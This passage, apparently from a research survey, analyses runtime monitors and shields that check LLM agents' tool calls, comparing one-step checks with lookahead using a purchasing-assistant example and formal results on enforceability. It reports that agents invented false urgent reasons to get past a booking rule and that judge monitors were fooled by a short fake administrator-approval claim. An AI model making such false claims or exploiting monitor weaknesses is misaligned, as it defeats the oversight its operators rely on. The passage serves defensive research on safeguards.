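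Unlike AgentSpec and Agent-C, the DTap version of LeanGuard models what tools do. Sankar and colleagues reviewed 199 tool contracts, which specify each tool's permitted arguments and its effects on data, such as reading a record or placing a trade. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the monitor can calculate that spending another 70 would exceed it. It models the call's immediate effect, but not other people's reactions or anything the agent could do afterwards.

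ShieldAgent uses model-checking software to check rules against facts it has already collected, whereas other researchers use such software to explore a system's future behaviour. ShieldAgent also compares acting with not acting only within the current step. It treats not acting as the baseline, although waiting in U2 leads directly to the dead end.

In their systematic review, Dantas and colleagues conclude that even ProbGuard, which forecasts violations from a model learned on earlier runs, gives only single-step or short-horizon guarantees. They say this is because a monitor cannot check actions the agent hasn't generated yet. That explanation is incomplete, because a classical shield has no access to the agent's future actions either, but it can use its environment model to check every action the agent could take.

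The review also grades the evidence using GRADE, a scale from medical research. The claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains gets the lowest grade, "Very Low", because it rests on two studies in narrow settings, one of Agent-C and one of AgentSpec.

### Why the environment model is usually missing

A classical shield needs a finite model, which is hard to write for a language-model agent. In Kamath and colleagues' formal description of such an agent, a tool can take any numbers or text as arguments and return any non-empty text. A modeller can group these possibilities into a few categories, as the purchasing table does with "approved" and "unapproved", but the categories must include everything relevant to the rules.

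Even a good set of categories is hard to apply to free text, because each reply has to be translated into a category. Sankar and colleagues' proofs don't cover the step from a conversation to a record of consent. In their experiments, a separate language model simulated the confirmation screen, and an audit found some incorrect confirmations, including one kind that dropped the customer's payment limit.

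In the DTap logs, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do.

| Calls | Number stopped | Main reason |
|---|---:|---|
| General shell commands | 2,728 | A command can do almost anything |
| Stock and option trades | 1,143 | Market orders without a price; no contract for option trades |
| Telecom records and other telecom tools | 1,082 | Unreviewed fields or ambiguous updates |
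| All other calls | 839 | No contract, or arguments outside the modelled range |

Outside the medical domain, where a failed registration step distorted the results, unmodelled effects accounted for 13% of stopped calls in attack runs and 15% in ordinary ones. Of 1,918 legitimate tasks that succeeded without LeanGuard and failed with it, only 67 first ran into an unmodelled effect, 60 of them in finance. Missing permissions stopped most of the others earlier, so the count is a poor guide to how many tasks would fail for lack of a model if agents had permission to make changes.

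A shield would face more gaps than these logs show. A contract describes what one call does directly, but the supplier's refusal to cancel at step 7 is another company's behaviour. Such behaviour may be missing from every tool description, and the agent's developer may learn of it only after something has gone wrong.

### How many requirements simple checks can enforce

The lack of a model would matter less if most rules needed only simple checks. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that many do. The paper first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, of which 49 had no stated requirements for the agent's behaviour and 19 had only vague goals. All five benchmarks with checkable rules that hold across tasks were for domain-specific agents, whose tasks and tools a developer can list in advance. It is much harder to write rules for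 general-purpose agents with access to a shell or the whole web.

Hong and colleagues then examined the individual requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an agent for medical records. They judged that program code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Simple measures suffice for 88 of those 93, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, or showing a fixed confirmation prompt. The other five need rules about the order of calls or tracking of where information flows. Language models generated the medical requirements, because that benchmark had none of its own. Without the medical requirements, the enforceable share is 59 of 69, or 86%.

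The remaining requirements concern things such as tone, invented information, set procedures in a conversation, and common-sense judgements. For example, the airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and code cannot reliably detect whether a message counts as asking.

Hong and colleagues also ran agents with and without the checks. When the requirements were only in the prompt, 20% to 78% of runs violated at least one requirement that code could have enforced. With the checks, no run did, again by construction. Task completion didn't fall. For GPT-5, it rose from 59% to 72% on the in-car tasks and from 68% to 70% on the 50 airline tasks, though the airline difference could be chance.

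Hong and colleagues counted a requirement as enforceable if code can reject the calls that break it. They did not examine whether an earlier, permitted call could make a later violation unavoidable. Their 93 requirements therefore show how much a monitor can do at the moment of a call, but not how many of them would also need lookahead.

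## How permitted calls can lead to a dead end

Suppose a reactive monitor guards the purchasing assistant. It has the company's two rules and the complete trace, and it works without errors. The following run is hypothetical, like the example.

- At step 5, the assistant proposes to reserve the item. This is not a payment and no deadline is running, so the monitor allows it. The supplier confirms the reservation.
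- At step 6, the assistant proposes to ask the manager for approval. This is not a payment either, and the assistant still has step 7 in which to pay or cancel, so the monitor allows it. The manager says no.
- At step 7, every option ends in a violation.

If the assistant now proposes to pay, the monitor blocks the call under Rule 1. If it proposes to cancel, the monitor allows the call because Rule 2 requires cancelling, but the supplier refuses. The deadline passes in both cases, and also if the assistant asks again or waits.

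Each of the monitor's decisions was correct by its own test. The assistant lost its last safe option at step 6, when it could still have cancelled but asked instead.

### Three tests for a proposed call

A safeguard can apply any of three tests to a proposed call, each stricter than the one before:

1. Does this call break a rule?
2. Does some compliant continuation still exist after this call?
3. Can the agent secure compliance after this call, whatever the environment answers?

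The run above used test (1). Now suppose the company adds a third rule that the assistant must wait one step after asking the manager before doing anything else. Asking at step 6 breaks none of the three rules, but the assistant must then wait at step 7 and misses the deadline even if the manager says yes. The trace becomes a bad prefix as soon as the assistant asks, so test (2) refuses the question even though test (1) permits it.

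Tests (2) and (3) differ in their quantifiers. Let $h$ be the trace so far, $\alpha$ the proposed call, $R$ the set of compliant executions, and $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ the environment's responses, limited to those that the safeguard considers possible. Test (2) requires

$$\exists o_1\,\exists \alpha_2\,\exists o_2\,\exists \alpha_3\ldots:\quad h\,\alpha\,o_1\,\alpha_2\,o_2\,\alpha_3\ldots\in R,$$

while test (3) requires

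$$\forall o_1\,\exists \alpha_2\,\forall o_2\,\exists \alpha_3\ldots:\quad h\,\alpha\,o_1\,\alpha_2\,o_2\,\alpha_3\ldots\in R.$$

Test (2) requires only one good trace, as if the agent could choose the manager's answer. Test (3) requires a strategy that gives the agent a suitable next call for every answer. The agent can base $\alpha_2$ on $o_1$, which it has already received, but not on $o_2$.

A specification is *satisfiable* if at least one execution complies with it, and *realizable* if the system has a strategy that complies however its environment behaves. "The manager approves the purchase" is satisfiable, since the manager may say yes, but it is not realizable, since the assistant has no strategy that guarantees approval. Tests (2) and (3) apply these two notions to the rest of a run that has already begun.

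The results in the example also depend on whether the safeguard has the supplier's cancellation terms:

| Test | Wait at step 6 | Ask at step 6 | Step 7, after the "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | permits | permits | permits cancelling |
| (2), rules only | permits | permits | permits cancelling |
| (2), with the supplier's terms | refuses | permits | refuses everything |
| (3), with the supplier's terms | refuses | refuses | never arises |

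If test (2) uses only the text of the rules, it does no better than test (1), because an accepted cancellation at step 7 would comply. If it also uses the supplier's terms, it already blocks the assistant from waiting at step 6, since every continuation then ends in a violation. But it still permits the question, because the manager might say yes. It detects the problem only after the manager says no, when blocking calls can no longer prevent a violation. Test (3) blocks the question while the reservation is open.

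Test (3) is only as useful as its list of possible responses. If the list omits responses that can happen, the test permits calls that turn out badly. If the safeguard has no information about the responses and counts every one as possible, the list includes the supplier refusing every cancellation and the bank refusing every payment. Test (3) would then forbid the assistant to reserve anything, even with the manager's approval.

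### Which test safeguards for agents apply

LeanGuard applies test (1). Sankar and colleagues prove that every call it allows satisfies the rules at the moment of the decision. Their theorem does not cover a deadline that expires because the agent did nothing useful, since there is no call to deny.

A monitor can calculate a call's effect and still apply only the first test. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each proposed call, projects the resulting state, and blocks the call if that state violates the rules. Otherwise the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current one. For the question at step 6, the projected state would be "reserved, one step left". No rule forbids that state, so the monitor would allow the call.

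*Sapien* (2026) presents a rule language whose monitor applies test (2) to the rules. The rules describe whole sequences of tool calls in an extended form of regular expressions, the notation programmers use for text patterns. The monitor permits a call only if the trace with that call added is the beginning of some admitted sequence. For example, if the company admits the sequence "reserve, ask, pay", the assistant may ask after reserving because "reserve, ask" is the beginning of that sequence. The monitor would detect the conflict with the third rule above if the admitted sequences took all three rules into account.

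The description of MENTOR contains both of the stricter tests. Anand and colleagues call a tool call safe if a complete, compliant trace still exists after it, which is test (2) if taken literally. However, their safeguard comes from a game in which the environment chooses the outcomes, and it marks calls that cause a violation immediately or make one unavoidable later, which corresponds to test (3). Someone who reimplemented the system from the one-sentence definition could end up searching for a single good trace, which would let the assistant ask at step 6.

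### Reporting a violation as early as possible

Researchers in runtime verification, the study of checking systems while they run, worked out much of this before language-model agents existed. Their monitors usually have no model of the system and observe only the beginning of an execution. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) point out that this can leave a monitor's verdict inconclusive.

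In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define three verdicts. A rule is *false* for a trace if no continuation of the trace satisfies it, *true* if every continuation does, and *inconclusive* otherwise. Their example is the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialization function. The verdict becomes permanently false if the bad event comes first, and permanently true if the initialization does. Until one of them happens, the verdict is inconclusive.

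The verdict is false exactly when the trace is a bad prefix, so these monitors apply test (2) to the rules. They also report a violation at the earliest possible step, because every bad prefix has a shortest beginning that is already bad. Other monitors wait for an *informative prefix*, a trace that itself shows why the rule has failed. Bauer and colleagues argue against waiting because it can delay the report. Under the company's third rule, their monitors would report a violation as soon as the assistant asked, one step before the deadline passed.

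To build such a monitor, an algorithm translates the rule and its negation into automata and deletes every state from which no accepted execution is possible. This provides lookahead only over what the rules permit. It needs no environment model, so it works for systems whose inner workings are unknown. Almost all the monitors for a standard collection of common rule patterns were small, with fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

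### Adding assumptions about the environment

Many continuations that the rules permit can't happen in practice. The supplier will not accept a cancellation at step 7, but a monitor without that fact has to treat it as possible. Leucker, in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, proposes a *predictive semantics* that considers only the continuations allowed by a model $\hat P$. The verdict for a trace $u$ and a rule $\varphi$ is false if

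$$\forall \sigma \text{ with } u\sigma\in\hat P:\quad u\sigma\not\models\varphi.$$

In words, every continuation that the model allows violates the rule. Like a shield's environment model, $\hat P$ must include everything the system can do and may include more. If it includes every conceivable sequence, the monitor gives the same verdicts as the one by Bauer and colleagues. If it matches the system exactly, the monitor has to determine before the first step whether all possible runs comply. This is *model checking*, a full analysis of the system in advance, with all the computation that requires. A designer can choose a model anywhere between these extremes.

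A useful model for the purchasing assistant could contain little more than the supplier's terms and leave the agent's choices open. The monitor's verdict would then become false right after the manager's "no", one step before the deadline passed. In the worst case, however, the monitor's size grows exponentially with the size of the model and doubly exponentially with the length of the formula that encodes the rules.

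Assumptions can also help with events that a monitor can't observe. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta use a system model to reason about both future and hidden behaviour. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends the idea to rules with exact times. In one example, the observations don't show whether an event $b$ occurred before time 20, so an ordinary monitor can't reach a verdict. A monitor whose assumptions include "no $b$ within ten time units after an $a$" can reach one at time 16.

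The same work adds a separate verdict for observations that contradict the assumptions. If the company had wrongly assumed that the supplier accepts cancellations at both steps, the refusal at step 7 would trigger this verdict, and someone could correct the model. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues would instead stop restricting the agent.

All of these monitors still check whether a good continuation exists. *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification* (Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues, 2024) uses *anticipation* to mean a monitor's ability to give a verdict as soon as it can be confident of one. Even a perfectly anticipatory monitor would remain inconclusive after the assistant asked at step 6, because the manager might say yes, so its verdict would be correct but too late to help.

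### Bad prefixes and losing states

Ehlers and Finkbeiner, in *Monitoring Realizability*, criticize the usual approach for its optimism. As long as one good future exists, the monitor raises no alarm, although that future may depend on someone else. They therefore separate what the system decides from what the environment decides, and they distinguish four situations:

- *Fulfilled*: every continuation complies.
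- *Realizable*: some continuations violate the specification, but the system can enforce compliance.
- *Unrealizable*: some continuations comply, but the environment can force a violation.
- *Violation*: no continuation complies.

A trace is *losing* if the system has no strategy that guarantees compliance from that point on. Every bad prefix is losing, but a losing trace need not be a bad prefix. Every dead end is a losing state.

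Ehlers and Finkbeiner construct an example in which a controller runs a car's ignition. It must charge a coil before each spark, may start charging only when it receives an ignition request, and must eventually answer every request with a spark. Suppose a request arrives and the controller fails to charge the coil in the next step. It has not violated the specification, because another request could still allow it to charge the coil. But if no further request arrives, it is not allowed to charge the coil and so can never produce the spark. The monitor reports "unrealizable" at once. In the run they show, another request does arrive, the controller charges the coil, and the status returns to "realizable". The controller was still faulty, and a monitor that waited for a bad prefix would have missed the fault.

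The purchasing assistant is in the same position between its question and the manager's answer. It is safe again if the manager says yes, but a violation is certain if the manager says no. If the manager happens to say yes every time, a company that checks only for broken rules won't notice that the assistant habitually reserves before it asks.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner also separate violations that the environment can force in finitely many steps from those it can force only by never cooperating. The assistant's deadline is of the first, urgent kind, since the violation is at most one step away. The ignition controller's missing spark is not urgent, because a further request remains possible at every point. They suggest that a pilot might make an emergency landing in an urgent case, and otherwise continue the flight and report the fault afterwards.

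In the worst case, constructing a monitor with this finer classification is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as is constructing an ordinary monitor.

### Events that a safeguard can't block

Control engineers also make this distinction. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of *supervisory control* for systems that move from event to event, such as factory machines. A supervisor can disable some events, such as a machine starting, but not *uncontrollable* events, such as a breakdown.

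Let $L$ be the set of event sequences the system can produce, $K$ the set of complete sequences that comply with the rules, $\overline K$ the set of all beginnings of sequences in $K$, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. The required behaviour $K$ is *controllable* if

$$\overline K\,\Sigma_u\cap L\subseteq \overline K.$$

This means that if a run can still end well, no possible uncontrollable event may change that. The purchasing example fails this condition. The sequence "reserve, ask" is in $\overline K$, because a yes and a payment could follow. But the manager could also say no, which is uncontrollable, and "reserve, ask, no" is not in $\overline K$. No supervisor can therefore permit exactly the compliant runs. It can enforce at most the largest controllable part of $K$, which here leaves out every run in which the assistant asks while holding an unapproved reservation.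 Repeated deletion finds this part, much as it finds the winning region of a safety game.

Computer security monitors have a similar limit. Schneider's classical theory assumed that a monitor can stop any action. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) separate the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks, administrative actions and user actions. They had to generalize safety properties to state which rules a monitor can enforce under these conditions.

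The company's rules show why. Both are safety properties, but a violation of Rule 1 is a payment, which the monitor can block, while a violation of Rule 2 occurs when time runs out, which no monitor can stop. But an uncontrollable event isn't always harmful. One of Ray's constructed rules says the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access. The safeguard can't prevent the revocation, but it can block every later message, which is all the rule requires.

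Ray also proves that a safeguard can enforce a safety property by refusing each action that would complete a bad prefix. The failed purchase doesn't contradict this, because the proof leaves out the time a block uses up.

### Where dead ends come from in tool use

Dead ends in tool use have at least four sources: deadlines, conflicting rules, irreversible effects and outcomes revealed late. They often occur together, as in the failed purchase. The agent evaluations described so far report the number of forbidden calls and completed tasks, but not how often an agent reached a state from which it could no longer be sure of complying, so the frequency of dead ends is unknown. The documented cases below show conditions that produce dead ends, but none shows an agent reaching one.

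When a rule has a deadline, waiting too long violates it. Without the two-step limit, the assistant could keep the reservation open until the manager changed their mind. The failed purchase is a constructed example, as is Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a car heading towards a cliff.

Two rules may be compatible in most runs and conflict only after certain events. Suppose a company adds to Ray's rule on revoked access a requirement that the assistant email a receipt within a day of each payment. The assistant makes a payment, and an hour later, before it has sent the receipt, the user revokes its access. The company's rule still requires it to send the receipt, but Ray's rule now forbids it to send anything. This example is also constructed, but it needs only two rules that each sound reasonable.

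Designers of automatically generated controllers look for such clashes in advance. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes the search for an *unrealizable core*, a group of requirements that no system can guarantee together. Its example contains two cores that share one requirement, and a repair has to resolve both. For the purchasing assistant, "never pay without approval" and "the order is eventually paid" form such a core, because the manager may never approve. One standard repair adds an assumption that rules out this behaviour, here "the manager eventually approves". This makes the specification realizable, but the manager can still keep refusing, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

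In travel-booking tests by Anand and colleagues, agents faced a related conflict, between a request and a rule. The manual permits business class only for an urgent reason and when no economy seat is available. Agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class anyway, or never booked anything. This was not a dead end under the rules, because an economy flight could have complied with the manual. But it shows that an agent may respond to a conflict by making a false claim, which could mislead any safeguard that accepts the agent's own account.

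**Irreversible effects** prevent a run from going back. Ray's constructed example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A safeguard can enforce this rule if it can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives, but not if it must decide before the payment whether to allow it. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the money can't be recalled. If it blocks the payment, it also stops runs that would have complied. Reversible steps can also become irreversible. The assistant could undo its reservation at step 6, but the reservation was binding at step 7, although the assistant had made no further commitment.

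When **a call's outcome is revealed late**, a safeguard has to decide without the fact that matters most. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) includes this delay in its formal description of an agent's run, where the record of each call has a result field that stays unavailable until the tool returns. In the DTap logs, for example, LeanGuard stopped stock orders that carried no price. Such an order executes at whatever price the market offers, so a monitor can't be sure beforehand that it will stay within a budget. Stopping the order avoids that risk, but the agent can't make the trade in that form.

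A well-written procedure can reduce this problem by ordering the calls so that the agent resolves uncertainties before it makes commitments. The travel manual used by Anand and colleagues requires the agent to check the distance before it books, and forbids flights for trips under 500 kilometres. An agent that follows this order learns which kind of ticket it may buy before it buys one. Because the person who wrote the rule has already looked ahead, a monitor that applies only test (1) can enforce it. The purchasing company could likewise require the assistant to obtain approval before it reserves.

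## When checking only the next call is enough

For many rules, no permitted call can lead to a dead end. For these rules, a reactive monitor keeps the agent as safe as a classical shield would, without needing an environment model. The main condition is that refusing a call never causes a violation.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or could have done instead, which restricts the rules it can enforce in three ways.

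- The rule must judge each run on its own. "The email reveals nothing about anyone's salary" does not, because it depends on whether the email would have been different if the salary had been different.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation may repair it. The program might stop right there, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will put it right.
- Every violation must show after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to intervene at some particular step.

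Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor of this kind enforces only safety properties. Schneider points out that there are also safety properties that no such monitor can enforce.

Forbidding additional runs never violates a safety property, so a monitor may enforce a stricter rule that is easier to check. For example, a monitor that refused every reservation would enforce both of the purchasing company's rules, including Rule 2, although the assistant could then never buy anything. Several monitors running side by side also enforce all their rules together, so a company can write one monitor per rule. Shields don't combine this easily, as the example of two simultaneous purchases showed.

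### An exact condition for tool calls

Ray proves a similar result for safeguards that refuse single tool calls and let the agent continue, and gives a condition that is sufficient as well as necessary. It uses the following terms.

- An *oracle predicate* is a yes-or-no fact about the proposed call and the history that the monitor receives without error, such as "this recipient is on the approved list".
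- A monitor is *sound* if the calls that run never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes.
- A monitor is *transparent* if it runs every call unchanged whenever the agent's proposals comply with the rules.

A refusal produces a no-op, which Ray deletes from the trace. A *good prefix* is a finite trace that is not a bad prefix. The theorem applies to a nonempty set $P$ of compliant executions and a fixed list of oracle predicates. A deterministic monitor can enforce $P$ soundly and transparently if and only if $P$ is a safety property and an automaton with access to the same predicates can recognize the good prefixes of $P$. The automaton has finitely many control states, registers that store values such as a customer's name, and counters, such as one per recipient.

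Ray proves that the condition is sufficient by having the monitor run the automaton alongside the agent and refuse any call that would take the automaton into a bad state. Every call that runs then leaves a good prefix, and a refusal adds nothing to the trace, so the monitor is sound. A compliant agent never proposes a call that leads to a bad state, so the monitor is also transparent.

For the other direction, suppose the monitor is sound and transparent but $P$ is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace $x$ violates $P$ even though every finite prefix of $x$ can be extended to a compliant trace. Suppose the agent proposes the calls of $x$ in order. At step $t$, the monitor has the same information as in some compliant run that starts with the same $t$ calls. It must allow the call in that run because it is transparent, and it is deterministic, so it also allows the call here. The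 monitor therefore allows all of $x$, which contradicts soundness because $x$ violates $P$.

The published proof has a slip here. To contradict soundness, it appeals to a bad prefix of $x$, but $x$ has none by construction. The argument works if "sound" means that the whole run complies. For safety properties, this definition and the published one agree on infinite runs, so the correction doesn't affect the monitors discussed here.

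Ray uses the monitor itself as the automaton, modified to reject a trace at the first call it refuses or changes. Transparency requires the monitor to allow every call in a good prefix, because every good prefix has a compliant continuation. Soundness requires it to stop every bad prefix. The modified monitor therefore accepts exactly the good prefixes.

### Why harmless refusals make lookahead unnecessary

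Deleting no-ops from the trace amounts to assuming that a refusal does no harm. Under this assumption, a short argument shows that a monitor needs no lookahead to keep the agent safe:

1. If a trace complies with the rules, refusing the next call leaves it unchanged, so it still complies.
2. The monitor could therefore refuse every later call, for ever, without a violation.
3. So every compliant trace is already winning, and a monitor that refuses only the calls that break a rule loses no safety.

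The shield's calculation gives the same answer. Each safe state now has a no-op that leads back to a safe state, so the first pass deletes nothing, and the winning region contains every state in which no violation has happened. Tests (1), (2) and (3) from the previous section also agree, because refusing everything from now on is a compliant continuation whatever the environment does.

Suppose the purchasing company drops Rule 2 and keeps only "never pay without approval". The assistant reserves the item and asks the manager, who says no. If the supplier refuses to cancel, the reservation stays open indefinitely, which may annoy the supplier but breaks no rule. The monitor blocks every attempt the assistant makes to pay. The shield needed the supplier's cancellation terms when Rule 2 applied, but they no longer affect any decision.

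A spending cap works the same way. Ray's automaton keeps a daily total for each recipient. If the cap is 500 euros and the assistant has already sent 450, the monitor allows a transfer of 50 but refuses one of 80, which leaves the total at 450. Even at exactly 500, the assistant can stay within the cap by sending nothing more. Waiting only helps, because each day's total starts at zero.

A monitor needs only two states to enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access", one for before the revocation and one for after it. Schneider draws an automaton with the same structure for a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The state after the read has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message.

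According to Ray, the theorem applies to AgentSpec and Progent as long as their rules rely on facts they can check without error. It also applies to monitors that can replace one call with another, and Ray proves that this ability doesn't let them enforce any more rules. When refusals are harmless, the safeguard never has to act on the agent's behalf, which it had to do under Rule 2.

A simple monitor can sometimes help the agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that deterministic checks before each call raised task success on a benchmark where tools carry out forbidden calls and the score depends on the final state of the data. The checks helped because some of the calls they blocked would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete.

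The argument for one-step checks depends on four premises: the rules concern only calls the agent itself executes, a no-op does no harm, the monitor evaluates its predicates correctly before the call, and the call's effect is known when the monitor decides.

### When the environment can complete a violation

A small change to Rule 1 breaks the first premise. Suppose the company instead forbids the assistant from holding a reservation that the manager has refused. The assistant makes a reservation and then asks the manager, who refuses it. Even without a deadline, the manager's answer alone turns a compliant trace into a violation, before the assistant can propose another call for the monitor to refuse. A safeguard could have prevented the violation only by refusing the reservation or the question, and a shield would have made the assistant ask before reserving.

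With their distinction between controllable and merely observable events, Basin and colleagues give an exact condition for rules of this kind. A monitor can enforce a rule $P$ only if

$$\forall \sigma\notin P\;\;\exists i:\quad \sigma_i \text{ ends with a controllable event}\;\wedge\;\forall\beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P,$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_i\beta$ range over the executions that can actually occur. In words, every violation must already be certain at some event that the monitor could have prevented. Together with two technical conditions, this is also sufficient. The empty trace must comply, and an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of a compliant execution.

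Two of their examples show that a rule about time can fall on either side:

| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| No login for three clock ticks after a failure | A login | Yes |
| A delivery within three clock ticks of each request | A clock tick | No |

The monitor can't prevent a failure or stop the clock, but it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed. For deliveries, it would have to refuse the fourth tick, which it can't do. It could avoid violations by refusing every request, but that would also stop runs in which the delivery would have arrived in time, so the monitor would not be transparent. Refusing calls can therefore make an agent wait but can't make it act in time.

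### When refusing a call has a cost

The premise that a no-op is harmless also fails under real-time deadlines. Schneider compares two versions of a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for too long. If the limit is in seconds, no monitor can enforce it by terminating the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is in execution steps, termination works because a stopped program takes no more steps. A monitor that has to notify the program and let it continue can't enforce even the step limit, since each further step counts towards it.

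The same distinction matters for Rule 2, whose steps are counted by a clock the assistant doesn't control. If the rule counted only the assistant's own steps, a safeguard could halt the assistant in state U1 and the deadline would never arrive. The company would technically have followed its rule, but the supplier would still be holding the item. A no-op would not help, because the assistant would then take another step.

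Ray's theorem can't represent Rule 2. Deleting the no-ops turns the trace "reserve, no-op, no-op" into "reserve", so the automaton can't distinguish an overdue reservation from a new one. No rule that can be violated just by waiting can be written in this form. Adding clock ticks to the trace would make Rule 2 expressible, but Ray's monitor can refuse any event in the trace, and no real monitor can refuse a tick. Such rules need Basin and colleagues' separate treatment of uncontrollable events.

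A refusal can also break a rule that has no time limit. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider consider a rule that a program must perform a certain action before it terminates. For an agent, this could be "send the customer a summary before the session ends". A monitor that can only respond by ending the session would break this rule whenever it intervened before the summary was sent. The three conditions from 2000 don't exclude such rules, so they give only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce.

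### When the monitor can misjudge a fact

The third premise fails if a rule depends on what a text means. One of Ray's rules forbids the assistant from emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Code can look up the recipient, but deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement, and in practice this is often left to a language model that makes mistakes.

To measure such mistakes, Ray had 23 models rate the risk of 132 task descriptions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Ninety-seven described ordinary user tasks and 35 an attacker's goals. When one of each was picked at random, the models rated the attack as riskier 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and counting ties as half. This is too unreliable for a strict monitor. With Gemma-2-9B and a threshold meant to miss at most 10% of violations, the monitor missed about 1% but blocked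 78% of the ordinary tasks.

The judges were also easy to mislead. Adding a 16-token claim that an administrator had approved the action raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in that test. The judges rated short descriptions rather than complete tool calls with their history, so these error rates may not apply to a deployed monitor.

Lookahead doesn't solve this problem, because refusing a call is still harmless here and a shield that relied on the same judge would let the same emails through. The company needs a better judge or a stricter rule that code can check. For example, it could require emails to unlisted recipients to use fixed templates with no free text. This would block some harmless emails, but the check would no longer depend on a model.

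Even predicates that look simple must be defined carefully. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one. A monitor that checks the email tool but not the shell would miss a command that posts the same text to a website.

### When the effect comes after the decision

Now suppose the company caps each purchase at 500 euros and the supplier adds shipping after payment. The monitor allows a payment of 480 euros, the supplier adds 40, and the total is 520. The monitor checked the amount in the call correctly, but the total also depended on the shipping added later.

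If the company knows that shipping never costs more than 50 euros, the monitor can refuse every payment above 450 euros. The bound on shipping is a small environment model that covers only the immediate outcomes of one kind of call. The monitor still doesn't need to compute what could happen after that, because as long as refusals remain harmless, the assistant can safely do nothing after any outcome within the cap.

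Hamlen and colleagues describe a delayed effect that is harder to handle. A service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. One program signals that it has finished, so the service lends the resource to another. Then the first program uses it again. A monitor that checks for use after release detects the violation only then, when both programs already have access.

To prevent this, the monitor would have to refuse the announcement whenever the program might use the resource again. No algorithm can decide that for arbitrary programs, because it would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. An agent could cause the same problem by reporting that it no longer needs to edit a shared file while keeping a working link to it. Changing the tool would be better here than adding lookahead. If giving up the file disabled the link, the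 agent's later attempt to write would fail, and the monitor would not have to predict it.

### Analysing the rules before the agent runs

Even where one-step checks are enough, a company may want to examine its rules in advance. A typo can produce a rule that never forbids anything, and the monitor would run it without reporting an error. Ray therefore asks whether an algorithm can decide, for any given rule automaton, if some sequence of calls reaches a bad state.

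For a restricted class of rules, an algorithm can decide whether checking only the next call is enough. The counters in these rules only increase, each comparison is between one counter and a fixed number, and what happens with one recipient doesn't affect the counters of another. Ray shows that the problem is then in PSPACE, which means an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the length of the rules, although it may take exponential time.

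The proof reduces infinitely many situations to finitely many. If $C$ is the largest number with which a rule compares a counter, all values above $C$ have the same effect, so the algorithm can replace a value $n$ by

$$\min(n,\,C+1).$$

Since the recipients are independent, it also needs to examine only one of them. If any recipient's total can exceed the cap, so can that one's total. The class includes spending caps, quotas, "authenticate before access" and "send nothing after access is revoked".

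The problem becomes undecidable if the rules may use two counters that the automaton can increase, decrease, and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Ray constructs a rule automaton that executes one instruction of a program at each event and enters its bad state when the program halts. An algorithm that always correctly decided whether such a rule ever forbids anything would solve the halting problem.

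Ordinary business rules can come close to this. A company might count open reservations and unused approvals, both of which rise and fall, and apply different rules when either count is zero. Capping both counts would make the number of states finite and the analysis possible again. Without a cap, the monitor can still check each call as it arrives, but no general method can analyse every such rule set beforehand.

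Some systems already include such advance checks. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written rules into checks on tool calls and verifies before the agent runs that these checks can function. This verification uses the rule, the tool descriptions and a fixed vocabulary, and needs no language model. *NOMOS* does not cover rules about what an agent may say.

A company can also test in advance whether refusing calls is enough to enforce a particular rule. Basin and colleagues prove that this question is decidable, and PSPACE-complete, for rules that a finite automaton can represent, given a list of the events that the monitor can't prevent. It is undecidable for rules that require a pushdown automaton, which adds an unlimited stack to the finite states. A finite automaton can represent Rule 2. If the list includes the clock, the test would show that no monitor can enforce this rule by refusing calls without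 also stopping compliant runs.

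## Why blocking calls does not get the task done

The purchasing company wants the agent to obey its two rules and also to buy the item. The second goal is the liveness property "the order is eventually paid", which a reactive monitor can't enforce. The monitor acts only when the agent proposes a call, and it never has grounds to refuse one under this property, because no finite trace violates a liveness property. Refusing a call also wouldn't make the agent propose the one that is missing.

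A monitor that blocks every call is perfectly safe when refusals do no harm. In Ray's terms it is sound but not transparent, because it also stops runs that would have complied. When Ray set a target of missing at most 5% of violations, the calibration procedure set all 23 judge models to block every action, because the sample contained too few violations to justify a less strict setting. Transparency doesn't guarantee completion either, because it only protects calls that the agent proposes, and an agent can comply with every rule while proposing nothing useful.

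### Holding a payment back

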